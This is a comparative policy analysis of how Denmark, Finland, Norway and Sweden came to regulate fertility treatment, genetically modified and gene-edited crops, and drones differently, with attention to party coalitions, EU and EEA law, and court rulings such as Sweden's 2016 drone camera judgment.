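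The leading explanation for such differences is the party system. *The Two Worlds of Morality Politics*, by the political scientists Isabelle Engeli, Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Lars Thorup Larsen, examines "morality issues", meaning disputes over death, reproduction and marriage. It divides Western Europe according to whether religion already separates the parties. In the religious world it does, usually because there is a Christian Democratic party, and a dispute over embryos becomes part of the existing conflict between the parties. In the secular world no major party has religious ties, so the same dispute doesn't match the divisions between parties and seldom reaches party politics. A country can have an established church and still belong to the secular world, as Britain does.

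Thomson's *Book Review* (2013) of the team's volume *Morality Politics in Western Europe* gives two examples. Spanish left-wing parties raised moral issues to distinguish themselves from the conservative Partido Popular, which responded by appealing to family values or, on abortion, to religion. In Britain, these issues hardly appeared in party manifestos.

A comparison of four countries on five issues found that the Netherlands and Spain, which had strong religious parties, ended up more permissive than Denmark and the United Kingdom, which had no such parties. This is because a religious party gives its secular rivals something to campaign against. Once the issue is on the agenda and most voters have stopped following the church, the rivals tend to win. Where no party gains from raising a subject, an old restriction can survive for decades.

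The result depends on what counts as permissive. For assisted reproduction, the team scored seven techniques, including insemination, IVF, egg and sperm donation, embryo testing and surrogacy, from 0 for a ban to 3 for full medical freedom, then added a score for public funding. It counted rules on who may be treated in the same-sex marriage score, because debate over those rules had mostly concerned lesbian couples. A country could therefore exclude single women without lowering its assisted reproduction score. The overall ranking also included euthanasia and marriage, where the Netherlands led Europe. Timing explains part of the gap, since Denmark opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2012 and Britain began to do so a year later.

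Other studies have tested the two-worlds theory on more countries. *Toward the permissive society?* (Studlar and Burns, 2015) followed abortion, the death penalty, euthanasia, same-sex marriage and reproductive technology in 24 Western democracies since the Second World War. Most countries became more permissive, but some countries and regions changed far more thoroughly than others, and considerable differences remained. *Morality policy processes in advanced industrial democracies* (Studlar, Burns and Cagossi, 2018) compared the two-worlds theory with an American theory, which holds that moral questions create their own kind of politics whatever the party system. The American theory had broader support across countries, while the two-worlds theory worked mainly in Europe. This is only a weak objection to using the two-worlds theory for the Nordic countries, but it is a reason not to apply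 it to the United States or Japan.

In *Four worlds of morality politics*, Hurka (2018) also asks whether parties compete over the issue or parliament settles it outside party competition. Some countries with a religious divide settle it outside party competition, while some without one have fierce party conflict. In Norway, the method changed during a single reform.

### Norway, January to May 2020

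*Attitudes to prenatal screening among Norwegian citizens* describes Norway's Biotechnology Act of 1994 as supposedly the world's first law on biotechnology in human medicine. The Act was strict and banned embryo research. Its 2003 replacement, passed while the Christian Democrat Bondevik was prime minister, kept that ban. A left-of-centre coalition without the Christian Democrats lifted it in 2007, but clinics still could not use donated eggs or treat single women.

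When the Christian Democrats joined Erna Solberg's Conservative-led government in January 2019, their 8 seats gave the coalition 88 of the 169 in parliament, three more than it needed for a majority. In return, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *‘Thriller’ ushers in biotech reforms*, the other three parties agreed not to change the biotechnology law, although two of them, the right-wing populist Progress Party and the Liberals, wanted to.

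In January 2020 the Progress Party left the government over its decision to bring home from Syria a Norwegian woman with suspected links to Islamic State, so that her sick child could be treated. Leaving also released the party from the pact. Its 27 seats, Labour's 49 and the Socialist Left's 11 added up to 87, a majority, and the three parties, which rarely agree, soon had a joint proposal. It covered egg donation, treatment for single women, earlier ultrasound scans and a blood test that detects conditions such as Down's syndrome in the foetus.

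Bioteknologirådet (2020), Norway's biotechnology advisory board, discussed egg donation at its meeting on 10 March and wrote to parliament's health committee on 2 April. The board left related matters, such as donor criteria and the age limit for recipients, for a later statement.

The Christian Democrats then demanded that all 169 members attend and vote as individuals, hoping that conservative members of the Progress Party would rebel. Some did, but a Liberal and a few Conservatives broke with their parties to vote for the changes, and the single members from the Reds and the Greens also voted in favour. On 26 May the changes passed by 89 votes to 80. The three parties' 87 seats plus the Red and Green members also make 89, so the number of rebels on each side seems to have been equal.

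Norwegian values can't have changed between January and May, and the main parties' positions hadn't either, since Labour, the Socialist Left and Progress had wanted changes before the pact broke. The pact's collapse freed Progress's 27 members to vote for changes they already supported. With the pact intact, Labour, the Socialist Left, the Reds and the Greens would have had only 62 votes between them, short of a majority. Because the pact broke over an unrelated quarrel, this is unusually good evidence that the coalition had kept the rule in place and that its collapse caused the change.

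Considerable evidence supports another explanation, that liberalisation was overdue and would have come soon under any government. Sweden had allowed egg donation for eighteen years. Norwegian SciTech News reported before the reform that the advisory board was already proposing egg donation on the model Denmark had started with. During the debate, a Progress Party member told parliament it was time to use the technology of 2020 rather than that of 2004. The Christian Democrats were polling below 3 percent, and they left government after the September 2021 election.

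Even so, reform after that election was less certain than it looks. Labour governed with the Centre Party, most of whose members had opposed the changes in 2020, and the Centre could have asked for a pact of its own. The view that reform was overdue also doesn't explain why Norway's delay was so much longer than its neighbours'. The two readings are best combined, with a majority for change building up over years and the coalition deciding when it could vote. The case is therefore strong evidence that the coalition affected the timing of reform, but weaker evidence that it affected the content.

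The amendments were selective. DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Norwegian Biotechnology Act and Related Guidelines* (2020) records that parliament kept the bans on surrogacy, on donated embryos and on combining a donated egg with donated sperm, so a single woman must use her own eggs. BCEPS's *New Norwegian Biotechnology Act*, from an ethics centre in Bergen, adds that a large majority followed the advisory board in banning gene tests sold over the internet, the first such explicit ban in Europe. *Overestimated technology*, however, describes the outcome on prenatal testing as far more liberal than the government had assumed.

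The public seems to have been more hesitant than the vote suggests. Kristensen and Lie (2025), in *From Restrictive to Permissive Legislation*, interviewed twenty Norwegian women who could have become egg donors and found them ambivalent about having a genetic child in another family. Twenty interviews conducted after the vote can't establish what the public thought in 2020, but nothing in them suggests that a sudden shift in opinion led to the law.

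### Denmark, Sweden and Finland as tests

Denmark had more conflict over fertility treatment than the two-worlds theory predicts. Its 1997 bill, which would have let doctors treat any woman, set off a major controversy, and parliament amended it to exclude lesbians and single women. Parliament lifted the ban in 2006 after a debate that split both the government and several parties. The Liberal spokesman explained that his party did not press its members on ethical matters. Neither decision required a religious party, since the Danish Christian party had no seats in parliament at either time.

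Sweden partly supports the theory. Carbin and colleagues find that when parliament opened treatment to lesbian couples in 2005, the Christian Democrats led the opposition, arguing that children have a natural right to a father. This fits the theory's description of the religious world. But a Social Democratic government had written the bill, which already excluded single women on the ground that a child needs two parents. The Christian Democrats sat in government from 2006 to 2014, and single women gained access under the next government, so a coalition effect like Norway's is possible for those years, but it can't explain the original exclusion. Embryo research doesn't fit the theory any better, because Sweden passed its permissive Act in March 1991 and the Christian Democrats first won seats under their own name that September.

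Danish law was another reason for the Swedish reform. Since 1985 Sweden had given donor-conceived children the right to learn the donor's identity, while Denmark kept donors anonymous. The Swedish government feared that lesbian couples would go to Denmark for treatment and have children who could never trace their origins. It loosened its law on access partly so that these couples could be treated in Sweden, where their children would have that right.

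Finland was permissive before it legislated. A first proposal failed in 1984, others followed every few years, and in the meantime doctors decided whom to treat. BioEdge's *Finland debates new fertility law* describes a parliamentary committee that first limited treatment to heterosexual couples and later produced a draft that included single women and lesbians. The 2006 Act confirmed their access but ended donor anonymity and surrogacy, so Finland's first fertility law restricted some patients' options. The theory explains how parties change rules, but it does little to explain a permissive regime that existed because there was no law.

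### Changes since 2024

Denmark has made egg donation easier. BioNews, a news service on fertility and genetics, reported that a law due to take effect on 1 January 2026 allows doctors to collect a donor's eggs without a named recipient, and allows clinics to freeze surplus eggs and give them to several women. In Norway, parliament voted in December 2024 to raise the limit for abortion on request from 12 weeks to 18, another defeat for the Christian Democrats, who had long defended the old limit.

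All five countries now allow egg donation and offer fertility treatment to single women. This wider access has created a problem that no national law can solve, because one donor's sperm or eggs can produce children in many countries and each country's limits apply only within its borders. The ethics councils of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have jointly called for international limits on the number of children per donor. BioNews' *Ethicists call for international limits on number of children per sperm donor* notes that no such limits exist.

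The record for this case is as follows.

- Layers: all four. Finland had no fertility law until 2006, the statutes differed in content and timing, and access in clinics often departed from the statute.
- Duration: eighteen years between Sweden's law on egg donation and Norway's. Rules on single women differed from the 1980s until 2020. Rules on testing for aneuploidy had not converged by 2020, and Norway's remained restrictive in 2026.
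- What ended it: separate national votes, without binding shared law. Norway's followed the collapse of a coalition pact.
- Driver: coalition politics for the timing of Norway's reform, with direct evidence in the pact and the vote. Inherited law, in the form of missing or older statutes, for Finland. For Sweden's late treatment of single women the driver is open, and a religious party explains neither the Danish ban nor its end.

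## Genetically modified and gene-edited crops, measured by votes, field trials and opinion polls

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had almost no shared law to follow when they wrote their fertility laws. For genetically modified crops, the three EU members share an EU legal framework, and Norway takes part in some of it through the EEA. The framework sets the approval process for products but leaves several decisions to national governments, which have made them differently.

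In the older kind of genetic modification, scientists insert a gene, usually from another species, into a plant. MON810, the only GM crop that farmers now grow in the EU, is a maize with a bacterial gene whose protein kills certain insects. Gene editing changes the plant's own DNA at a chosen place. With CRISPR, the best-known tool, an enzyme cuts the DNA and the cell often makes a small mistake when repairing it. That mistake can switch off a gene that makes the plant vulnerable to disease. The finished plant may contain no foreign DNA, and a laboratory may be unable to tell it from a natural mutant. Breeders have long created random mutations with radiation and chemicals, and the EU exempts the resulting plants from its GM rules. The main dispute of the past decade was whether it should also exempt edited plants.

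### Where the common procedure leaves room

A 2001 directive covers the release of GM organisms into the environment, including field trials. Nearly all commercial applications follow the four-step procedure in the 2003 regulation on GM food and feed.

1. A company applies, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks to health and the environment.
2. The European Commission drafts a decision, and officials from the member states vote on it in a standing committee.
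3. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the member states vote again in an appeal committee.
4. If there is still no majority, the Commission decides. It has normally approved the product.

Member states have almost always been too divided to reach a majority, so one country's vote has rarely changed the outcome. The votes are still useful evidence of what a government was willing to support in public when doing so carried little risk.

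Governments have more influence at home. Each country decides on field trials in its own territory and can write rules to keep GM crops apart from other crops. Since 2015, it can also ban the cultivation of a GM crop that the EU has approved. Until the EU's highest court settled the question in 2018, national authorities also had to decide whether the legal definition of a GM organism covered edited plants. Norway observes EU committees without a vote, but it can apply its own criteria to some products.

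### Three measures that rank the countries differently

Eriksson and colleagues compiled data on votes, field trials and opinion polls up to 2017. The table compares their figures, with the areas they list separately for each crop added together.

| | Votes for GM food and feed in the standing committee, 2003–2015 | Field trials of GM plants | Area of trials | Support for GM food, 1996–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
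| Finland | Every vote | 20 since 1995, the last authorised in 2013 | About 7 hectares | Much higher at first, then down to the others' level |
| Sweden | 54 of 61 | The most of the four, and the only ones still running in 2017 | About 1,380 hectares, 1998–2016 | Mostly 25–40% |
| Denmark | 38 of 61 | 38 in the 1990s, 17 since 2005, none after 2013 | About 65 hectares, 2005–2013 | Mostly 25–40% |
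| Norway | No vote | None approved under its 1993 Act in this period | None | Mostly 25–40% |

Finland's votes were the most favourable, but its field trials covered no more land than a small farm. Sweden's trials covered about 200 times as much, two-thirds of it potatoes grown between 1998 and 2000. Denmark voted for approval least often but hosted nearly three times as many trials as Finland.

The measures disagree partly because a trial happens only if someone applies to run one. Sweden had companies that wanted to test GM potatoes and sugar beet, and its universities continued running trials after the companies stopped. Research institutes and a few small breeders ran most of Finland's early trials. The number of trials therefore depends on where plant breeders work as well as on how strict the authorities are. It also depends on whether companies expect approval in the rest of Europe.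 Across the EU, notifications of new trials fell from an average of 123 a year in 1991–2012 to fewer than 13 a year in 2013–2017, because seed companies no longer expected to get products approved.

Plant scientists who want wider use of gene technology wrote the paper, and their view affects how they describe the votes but not the count itself, which comes from another study. They treat a vote for approval as a vote for the science, since EFSA had found the products safe. But the 2003 regulation lets decision-makers weigh legitimate factors besides EFSA's opinion, so a government could accept the safety finding and still vote no. Sweden did much the same in 2017, when it voted against the cultivation of two types of maize that tolerate the weedkiller glufosinate. Its environment minister argued that growing them would conflict with the national goal of a non-toxic environment.

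### Why opinion doesn't explain the votes

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular survey, asked people whether GM food should be encouraged. Support stayed similarly low in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Sweden nevertheless voted for 89 percent of the GM products and Denmark for 62 percent, while Norway had the strictest law of the three.

Finland is a better test of whether governments follow opinion, because public support there fell from its high level of the late 1990s to its neighbours' level by 2010. Its government still voted for every product in the standing committee until 2015, and for nearly every one in the appeal committee.

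Opinion could still matter, because the poll measures how many people object but not how strongly. A government can ignore a sceptical public more easily if few people raise the subject. When Finnish researchers planted GM potatoes and birches around 1990, they sent out a press release and invited journalists to the fields, but nobody took an interest. In Denmark, the American seed company Monsanto stopped all its trials in 2013, partly because of public resistance and partly because the crops had performed poorly.

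People's purchases also differ from what they tell pollsters. In an experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers sold fruit at roadside stalls in several countries and labelled some of it as GM but unsprayed. At equal prices, the GM-labelled fruit made up about a fifth of sales, and in Sweden a 15 percent discount raised that share to 43 percent. A 2017 Norwegian survey found 15 percent of consumers positive about GM products in shops and 50 percent negative, although a network that campaigns for GM-free food had commissioned it.

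### Norway's extra criteria

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 has three criteria besides safety: social benefit, sustainable development and ethics. The most thorough review of the Act, the Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology's *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023), found the law largely unchanged after thirty years.

Its application did change. Authorities at first treated any GM organism they had not yet assessed as illegal, even if the EU had approved it. In 2014 the environment ministry concluded that nine such products were legal because nobody had actively banned them. In 2017 the government banned four of the nine, three types of oilseed rape and one of maize, and left the other five, all carnations, on the market.

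The maize, known as 1507, is the only product that Norway has banned on the extra criteria alone, according to *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026), a statement by Bioteknologirådet, the country's biotechnology advisory board. The government's reason was that farmers abroad grow it with glufosinate, a weedkiller that Norway doesn't allow. A few months earlier, Sweden had voted against 1507 and another type of maize because of the same weedkiller, but it cited an environmental goal rather than extra criteria.

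The criteria let Norway refuse a product that the EU has approved, but not approve one that the EU has refused. No authority has yet used them in a product's favour. They are also hard to apply. Regulations list questions for applicants on sustainability, social benefit and ethics, but the board found that applications usually lacked the information needed to answer them.

By mid-2026 the EU had approved roughly 100 GM products for food and feed, and Norway had approved one, an oil from GM rapeseed for farmed fish. The extra criteria can't account for most of that gap, because they don't cover processed products such as oil and meal. A more important reason is that the 2003 EU regulation still isn't part of the EEA Agreement, so each company must apply separately to sell in a small market. Demand was low too. Until 2013 the Norwegian fish feed industry obtained a yearly exemption that let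 it use 19 GM products without approval, but it never used any of them, so the food authority ended the exemption in 2014.

### Denmark's rules for crops that nobody grew

Denmark's coexistence rules, which keep GM crops from mixing with conventional and organic ones, were the first in the EU, according to Vintersborg and Pedersen's *Coexistence of genetically modified, conventional and organic crops in the Nordic countries* (2007). They took effect in 2005 and required minimum distances between fields and a course for GM farmers. Farmers would also pay 100 Danish kroner for each hectare of GM crops into a fund to compensate neighbours whose harvest lost value because of mixing.

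The other Nordic governments were working on similar rules, and their officials met for two workshops and a seminar in 2005 and 2006. The Danish model seems to have influenced the Norwegian and Swedish drafts. Vintersborg and Pedersen expected Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden all to have rules by early 2008. Finland's government put a bill to parliament in 2009, but it stalled for years and was only moving again in 2017. Some Finnish academics had protested that the bill would put GM farmers at a disadvantage. The communication between governments described earlier spread the idea of a rule faster than governments adopted one.

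Denmark was the only Nordic country to use the 2015 EU directive that lets member states ban approved crops for reasons other than safety. According to the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, Finland and Sweden did not use it because the crops in question were types of maize that are irrelevant to farming so far north. Danish farmers, by contrast, grew maize on 124,000 hectares in 2005.

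Climate explains why Denmark had to decide whether to allow genetically modified maize, but not why it chose a ban. As with fertility treatment, a minority government could not maintain its own policy. A majority in parliament overruled the environment and food minister, whose party governed alone, and had Denmark excluded from the approvals of four types of maize that EFSA and Danish experts had considered safe to grow.

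### When an edited plant counts as a GMO

The EU definition of a genetically modified organism (GMO) dates from 1990, long before CRISPR. The Nordic countries interpreted it differently for several years.

In November 2013 the American company Cibus asked Finland's Board for Gene Technology whether its oilseed rape, edited with a method older than CRISPR, was a GMO. The board replied in January 2014 that it was not, and Swedish authorities took the same position. In November 2015 the Swedish Board of Agriculture told two research groups that they needed no GMO permit to plant CRISPR-edited thale cress, a small weed that laboratories use as a model plant, provided it contained no foreign DNA. Finland gave the University of Turku a similar answer in May 2016. This ruling was provisional, covered only those plants and required the university to sequence their whole genome before any field trial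 to prove that no foreign DNA remained.

Both countries classified the plant by what it contained. Norway instead classified edited plants by how they were made, and in April 2017 its parliament voted unanimously that they should remain under the Gene Technology Act. Denmark had no official position at that point.

The difference had little practical effect. Eriksson and colleagues did not know whether anyone had planted the thale cress outdoors. The only edited plant they could identify outdoors in the region was cabbage that a Swedish researcher grew in a garden in 2016 and served to a journalist.

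On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for mutated plants does not extend to newer methods. Sweden had argued before the court that changes of fewer than 20 DNA letters should not count. The judgment made edited plants GMOs in every member state, so the Finnish and Swedish rulings lost their basis. This ended a difference between member states that years of correspondence and consultation had not resolved.

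### Farmers, seed companies and the EEA

The Nordic countries with more organic farmland generally had looser rules on GM crops, the opposite of what we would expect if organic farmers were the main opponents. Vintersborg and Pedersen give the organic share of farmland as 17 percent in Sweden, 7.6 in Finland, 6 in Denmark and 4.2 in Norway. But most of Sweden's organic land was grass, and only 5 percent of its cereals were organic, so the figures probably overstate how many Swedish farmers had reason to worry about nearby GM crops.

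Having a seed industry doesn't explain the votes either. Danish firms developed GM fodder beet, sugar beet and ryegrass, so Denmark had more to sell than Finland, yet it voted for approval less often. Industry better explains the field trials. Sweden's potato trials, for example, included work by Amylogene, a company that developed a potato for industrial starch. Farmers in Sweden grew a GM starch potato commercially in 2010 and 2011, before it was withdrawn from the market.

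The positions of farmers' unions match the contrast between Norway and Sweden better. Norwegian farmers' organisations joined environmental groups and food retailers in the network for GM-free food, and they reject even GM animal feed. The Federation of Swedish Farmers wants looser rules, so that farmers can use a new trait whatever technique produced it. But there is no clear record of these organisations changing a decision, and the Norwegian unions may have grown used to a strict law as much as they caused it. Farmers' use of GM feed also follows national rules only loosely. Danish livestock farmers import much of their protein feed as GM soy, whereas Swedish dairies kept a policy against GM feed until 2014, and the largest, Arla, paid farmers to continue without it.

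Norway can restrict GM products the EU has approved because of an adaptation that came with its EEA status. EU members had no equally broad right, at least not before 2015. Norway also had the political will to use this right, as parliament showed by writing the extra criteria into the 1993 Act before the EEA Agreement took effect. The board describes this as a deliberate political choice to regulate more broadly than the EU.

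### The EU regulation of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). "New genomic techniques" is the EU's term for gene editing and some related methods. The regulation covers plants whose changes breeders could also achieve by crossing related species, and divides them into two categories. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the old rules.

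- **Category 1** plants could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The criteria limit the size and number of the changes. GMO rules will not apply to these plants, though seed packets must carry a label and a public database will list every variety.
- **Category 2** plants have more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labelling, with some simplifications.

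The new law puts any plant designed to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide into category 2, however small the genetic change. In this respect it is stricter than the Finnish and Swedish rulings. Both countries cleared Cibus's weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape in 2014, but it would now need authorisation.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) confirms that countries may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, but not of category 1 plants. For category 1 plants, countries may take only limited measures to protect organic farms, particularly in places such as small Mediterranean island states. Organic farmers may use neither category, although accidental traces of category 1 plants in their harvest will not break the rules. The parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary had objected, arguing that the matter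 should remain national, according to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026).

Authorities will also have less freedom in applying the rules. A researcher who wants to plant a category 1 crop in a trial asks the national authority to confirm its status. The authority has 30 working days to report, and the Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If any of them makes a reasoned objection, the decision moves to EU level. A lenient authority will therefore be unable to interpret the criteria on its own, the way the Finnish and Swedish boards once did.

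All three Nordic EU members now seem to be on the permissive side. Denmark was chairing the Council when it reached the deal with Parliament in December 2025, ten years after the Danish ban on four types of maize. Landbo's presentation for the Danish food and farming agency, *Reguleringen af planter frembragt med visse nye genomteknikker (NGT)* (2026), urges breeders to use the new opportunities and begin trials under the existing rules. A Finnish government statement, *EU edistää uusien genomitekniikoiden käyttöä kasvinjalostuksessa* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026), presents the regulation as helping sustainable farming and innovation.

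The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then the European Commission still treats edited plants as GMOs. The change does not cover older GM crops, so countries can still differ in how they vote on those crops and whether they ban their cultivation.

### Norway's undecided response

The regulation is relevant to the EEA, so Norway should eventually adopt it. Aasen (2026), in *Nye GMO-regler i EU*, calls it highly uncertain whether that will happen within the EU's two years. Aasen, who leads the advisory board, points out that the 2003 regulation on GM food and feed is the oldest item on the list of EU laws that the EEA countries have yet to adopt. *EU clears the way for CRISPR crops*, by the Norwegian research institute NIBIO, quotes NIBIO researcher Tage Thorstensen, who is more optimistic and expects Norway to follow quickly because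 different rules would disrupt trade. Thorstensen has an interest in the outcome because he developed a CRISPR-edited lettuce that is waiting for a field trial. He is also a co-author of Eriksson and colleagues' review.

In May 2025 Norway's Parliament revised the Gene Technology Act, dropping the extra criteria for field trials from 1 October 2025 but keeping them for products on the market. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reported in *Norway's Parliament revises GMO law, retains precautionary stance* (2025) that the Norwegian GMO Network was largely pleased. In March 2026 the environment agency approved the first GM field trial in the Act's 33 years, of a potato that resists blight. The timing suggests that the criteria had been an obstacle, although one application is little evidence.

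The advisory board's opinion has changed more. In *A forward-looking regulatory framework for GMO* (2018), every member of the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board wanted to keep social benefit, sustainability and ethics in the assessment. In June 2026, 10 of 15 members wanted to abolish these criteria. They argued that the criteria add little to the EU's safety checks and discourage research, and that Norway could still ban cultivation under the EU's 2015 directive. The other five valued the criteria as democratic control over gene technology and as protection for Norway's small farms and fragile ecosystems.

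None of the fourteen members who gave their opinion in 2018 was among the fifteen in 2026, so the board's reversal reflects the views of new members. Because the government appoints them, the reversal alone can't show that expert advice is pushing the government towards the EU, but it does remove a source of resistance. The majority also wants Norway to adopt the 2003 regulation without special conditions, and the government has signalled that it wants to adopt it.

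### Two pairs outside the Nordic region

Australia and New Zealand share a food standards code but have separate laws on growing GM crops. In 2013, in response to a request from the forestry institute Scion, New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority decided that trees produced with two early gene-editing methods were not GMOs. The High Court overturned the decision in 2014 because the list of exempt techniques was complete, and the authority could not add methods that merely resembled those on it. In 2018 the EU's court interpreted an exemption similarly narrowly.

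In 2017 Eriksson and colleagues reported that Australia and New Zealand both regulated edited plants as GM. Australia changed its regulations in 2019 to exempt edited plants in which the cell repairs the cut in its DNA without a template supplied by scientists. New Zealand needed a new law to do the same. In December 2024 its government introduced a Gene Technology Bill modelled partly on the Australian system, but parliament had not passed it by the end of 2025. New Zealand First, a small party in the governing coalition, had doubts about the bill.

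Comparing Australia and New Zealand supports inherited law as a driver, because a court's interpretation of an old exemption kept New Zealand's rules in place while Australia changed its own. Economic interests could also explain the difference, since Australian farmers grow GM cotton and canola, while New Zealand has no commercial GM crops and its food exporters benefit from a natural image. Coalition politics may also have slowed New Zealand's bill, as it did with egg donation in Norway.

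England and Scotland both followed the EU's GM rules until Britain left the bloc, but they applied them differently. In 2015 the Scottish government banned GM cultivation under a new EU directive, and England did not. After Brexit, the Precision Breeding Act of 2023 removed certain gene-edited plants in England from the GM regime, and its detailed rules took effect in November 2025. The Scottish government declined to join, saying it wanted to stay aligned with the EU. GMWatch's *Review 606* describes deregulation as coming to the UK first and the EU second.

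The EU has since moved towards England's looser rules, so the Scottish government's stated reason now supports loosening Scotland's rules too. Northern Ireland has a third system because it still follows some EU law on goods under the post-Brexit settlement. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the UK environment department, treats the new EU regulation as falling within that settlement.

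This is the reverse of the Nordic case. Binding EU law had kept England's and Scotland's rules on edited plants alike, and they diverged within a few years of its removal. But the governing parties also differed, with Conservatives in London and the Scottish National Party in Edinburgh. The end of EU law allowed the split, while party politics more likely explains each government's choice.

The record for this case is as follows.

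- Layers: content and application above all. Denmark's coexistence rules were also a difference in existence, since Finland still had none in 2017. Timing may become the main difference if Norway adopts the 2026 regulation late.
- Duration: Norway's extra criteria have differed from EU law since 1993 and still apply to products on the market. Finland and Sweden's more lenient interpretation for edited plants lasted from 2014 to 2018.
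- What ended it: the EU court's 2018 judgment ended the differences over edited plants among EU members, and the 2026 regulation will replace it from July 2028. Nothing has yet ended Norway's separate regime or the national differences over older GM crops.
- Driver: binding common law for convergence on edited plants, with direct evidence in the judgment. For Norway, EEA status together with a deliberate choice in 1993. For Denmark's 2015 ban, a parliamentary majority that overruled a minority government, on a crop that hardly concerned its northern neighbours. Public opinion fails as an explanation of the votes, and why Denmark voted for approval less often than Sweden is open.

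## Drones, before and after a common EU law

The EU regulated small drones only after they were in use, whereas its rules for GM crops came before most of the products existed. Until 2018, EU aviation law covered only unmanned aircraft heavier than 150 kilograms, so Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden each wrote rules for the lighter ones that photographers, surveyors and hobbyists fly. On 31 December 2020 an EU regulation replaced most of those rules, so the same four countries can be compared before and after.

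### Four sets of national rules

The countries introduced drone rules at different times. Denmark had rules for unmanned aircraft of up to 25 kilograms by 2004, Sweden issued its own in 2009 and Finland in 2015. Norway had no drone-specific rules, and its aviation authority treated drones like any other aircraft, until a separate regulation took effect on 1 January 2016, according to NORED's *Nytt regelverk modellfly og RPAS* (2015).

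The content of the rules differed too. The table shows what a photographer with a 1.4-kilogram drone needed in spring 2017 to photograph a building in a town for pay. The Danish entries come from *Regulering af droner i Danmark og internationalt* (Villadsen, Østergaard and Sylvest, 2017), a Danish Technological Institute report. Most of the others come from *Drone legislation guide* (Axelsson and Ader, 2017), a handbook for Arctic researchers.

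| | Before the flight | Distance and privacy | Maximum height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Register the drone, insure it, hold a certificate from an approved school (minimum age 18), tell the police 24 hours ahead | Inform owners, or get their permission, when flying close to or over private property | 120 m in towns, 100 m elsewhere |
| Finland | Notify the transport agency online (€20 a year), insure the drone, keep a flight log | Written safety assessment for flights over cities or crowds | 150 m |
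| Norway | Send the aviation authority a declaration, keep an operations manual, insure the drone | 50 m from people, vehicles and buildings, unless those concerned agree | 120 m |
| Sweden | Get a permit from the transport agency and another from the county board for the camera | 50 m from people | 120 m |

Rules for hobbyists differed even more. Denmark banned all recreational flights in built-up areas, while Finland let hobbyists fly drones of under 3 kilograms over cities if they knew the area and had made sure the flight was safe. According to UAS Vision, Kari Wihlman, who headed the Finnish agency, called its regulation the most liberal in Europe, "if not in the whole world".

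Different groups had prepared the rules in Denmark and Finland. In Denmark, a working group from the ministries of justice, business, defence and transport spent almost two years on its recommendations, and the resulting rules paid close attention to privacy and the police. Finland's agency worked closely with the drone industry. In an interview with Robotics Law Journal (2016), the agency said it had borrowed few ideas from abroad because its approach was so liberal. This contrast fits the idea that advisory bodies shape the rules, but a government already worried about privacy would also be more likely to invite its justice ministry.

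### The Swedish camera ruling

The second Swedish permit in the table resulted from a court judgment. On 21 October 2016, Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court decided two cases about cameras, both published in Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *HFD 2016 ref. 71* (2016). One applicant ran a small business photographing buildings from a drone, for customers who preferred pictures without people. The other wanted to film journeys with a phone fixed to a car windscreen or a bicycle's handlebars.

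Both cases depended on the definition of a surveillance camera in the Camera Surveillance Act. The Act covered cameras put up in a way that allowed them to be used to monitor people without being operated on the spot. Pointing such a camera at a public place required a permit. The court considered the definition in three steps.

1. **Had someone put the camera up?** The court said yes in both cases. A camera on a moving object counts if the arrangement has some permanence, and attaching it again and again is enough, even if the owner removes it after each trip.
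2. **Did someone operate it on the spot?** The drone pilot controlled the camera from the ground, clearly apart from where it was. The driver or cyclist sat right next to the phone, switched it on and off, and chose what it filmed by steering. The phone therefore fell outside the Act.
3. **Could the drone's camera monitor people?** The photographer argued that safety rules kept the drone 50 metres from people, too far for the camera to identify anyone. The court held that only the camera's potential use mattered. Because a drone moves, its camera isn't always too far away to identify people.

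The definition had hardly changed since 1977, but its wording could be read either way. In 2015 a lower court had ruled that it did not cover a drone kept in the pilot's view, because the pilot operates it on the spot. An appeal court reversed that decision, noting that the Act exempted cameras on military aircraft, including unmanned ones, from the permit requirement, which would make little sense if the Act didn't apply to drones. The legislators therefore seem to have assumed in 2013 that the Act covered drones, but there is no sign that they meant to stop a photographer from taking pictures of houses.

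Sweden's county boards could grant a permit only if the interest in surveillance outweighed people's interest in not being watched. The data protection authority advised them that purely commercial filming would very rarely qualify. An application cost 3,700 Swedish kronor and took two to three months or more, according to NJORD Law Firm's *Swedish setback, but new law in the pipeline*. Another law firm, Foyen Advokatfirma (2017), advised that the Act applied even with the camera switched off, but that estate agents could still photograph a house and its garden, since these are not public places.

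The industry group UAS Sweden warned of heavy job losses, but its estimate rose within days. DroneLife (2016) reported an estimate of over 3,000 jobs on 24 October. Fox News' *Swedish industry laments new rules on drones with cameras* reports that the group's head spoke of 5,000 two days later. Nearly 1,600 businesses, public bodies and individuals held a transport agency permit for drones that November, so the estimates imply an average loss of about two or three jobs per permit holder. Many holders were universities, municipalities or private individuals, so both figures look high.

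### Nine months to repeal

Members of parliament from the governing Social Democrats and the opposition Moderates both asked the justice minister what he would do. On 22 December 2016 he replied in writing that companies needed a quick solution and that his ministry had sent out a proposal for comment (Johansson, 2016). The government's bill, *Kameraövervakningslagen och möjligheterna att använda drönare* (Regeringen, 2017), followed in April 2017. It exempted drones from the Camera Surveillance Act unless a public authority was doing the filming, and left privacy to general data protection law.

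The government gave three main reasons. The permit requirement threatened jobs and technical development in a fast-growing industry. It put Swedish companies at a disadvantage, because companies established in other EU countries weren't covered by the Act and could film in Sweden without a permit. And Sweden would probably have to abolish it anyway, because the EU's new data protection regulation, due to apply from May 2018, left little room for a general permit requirement in the private sector.

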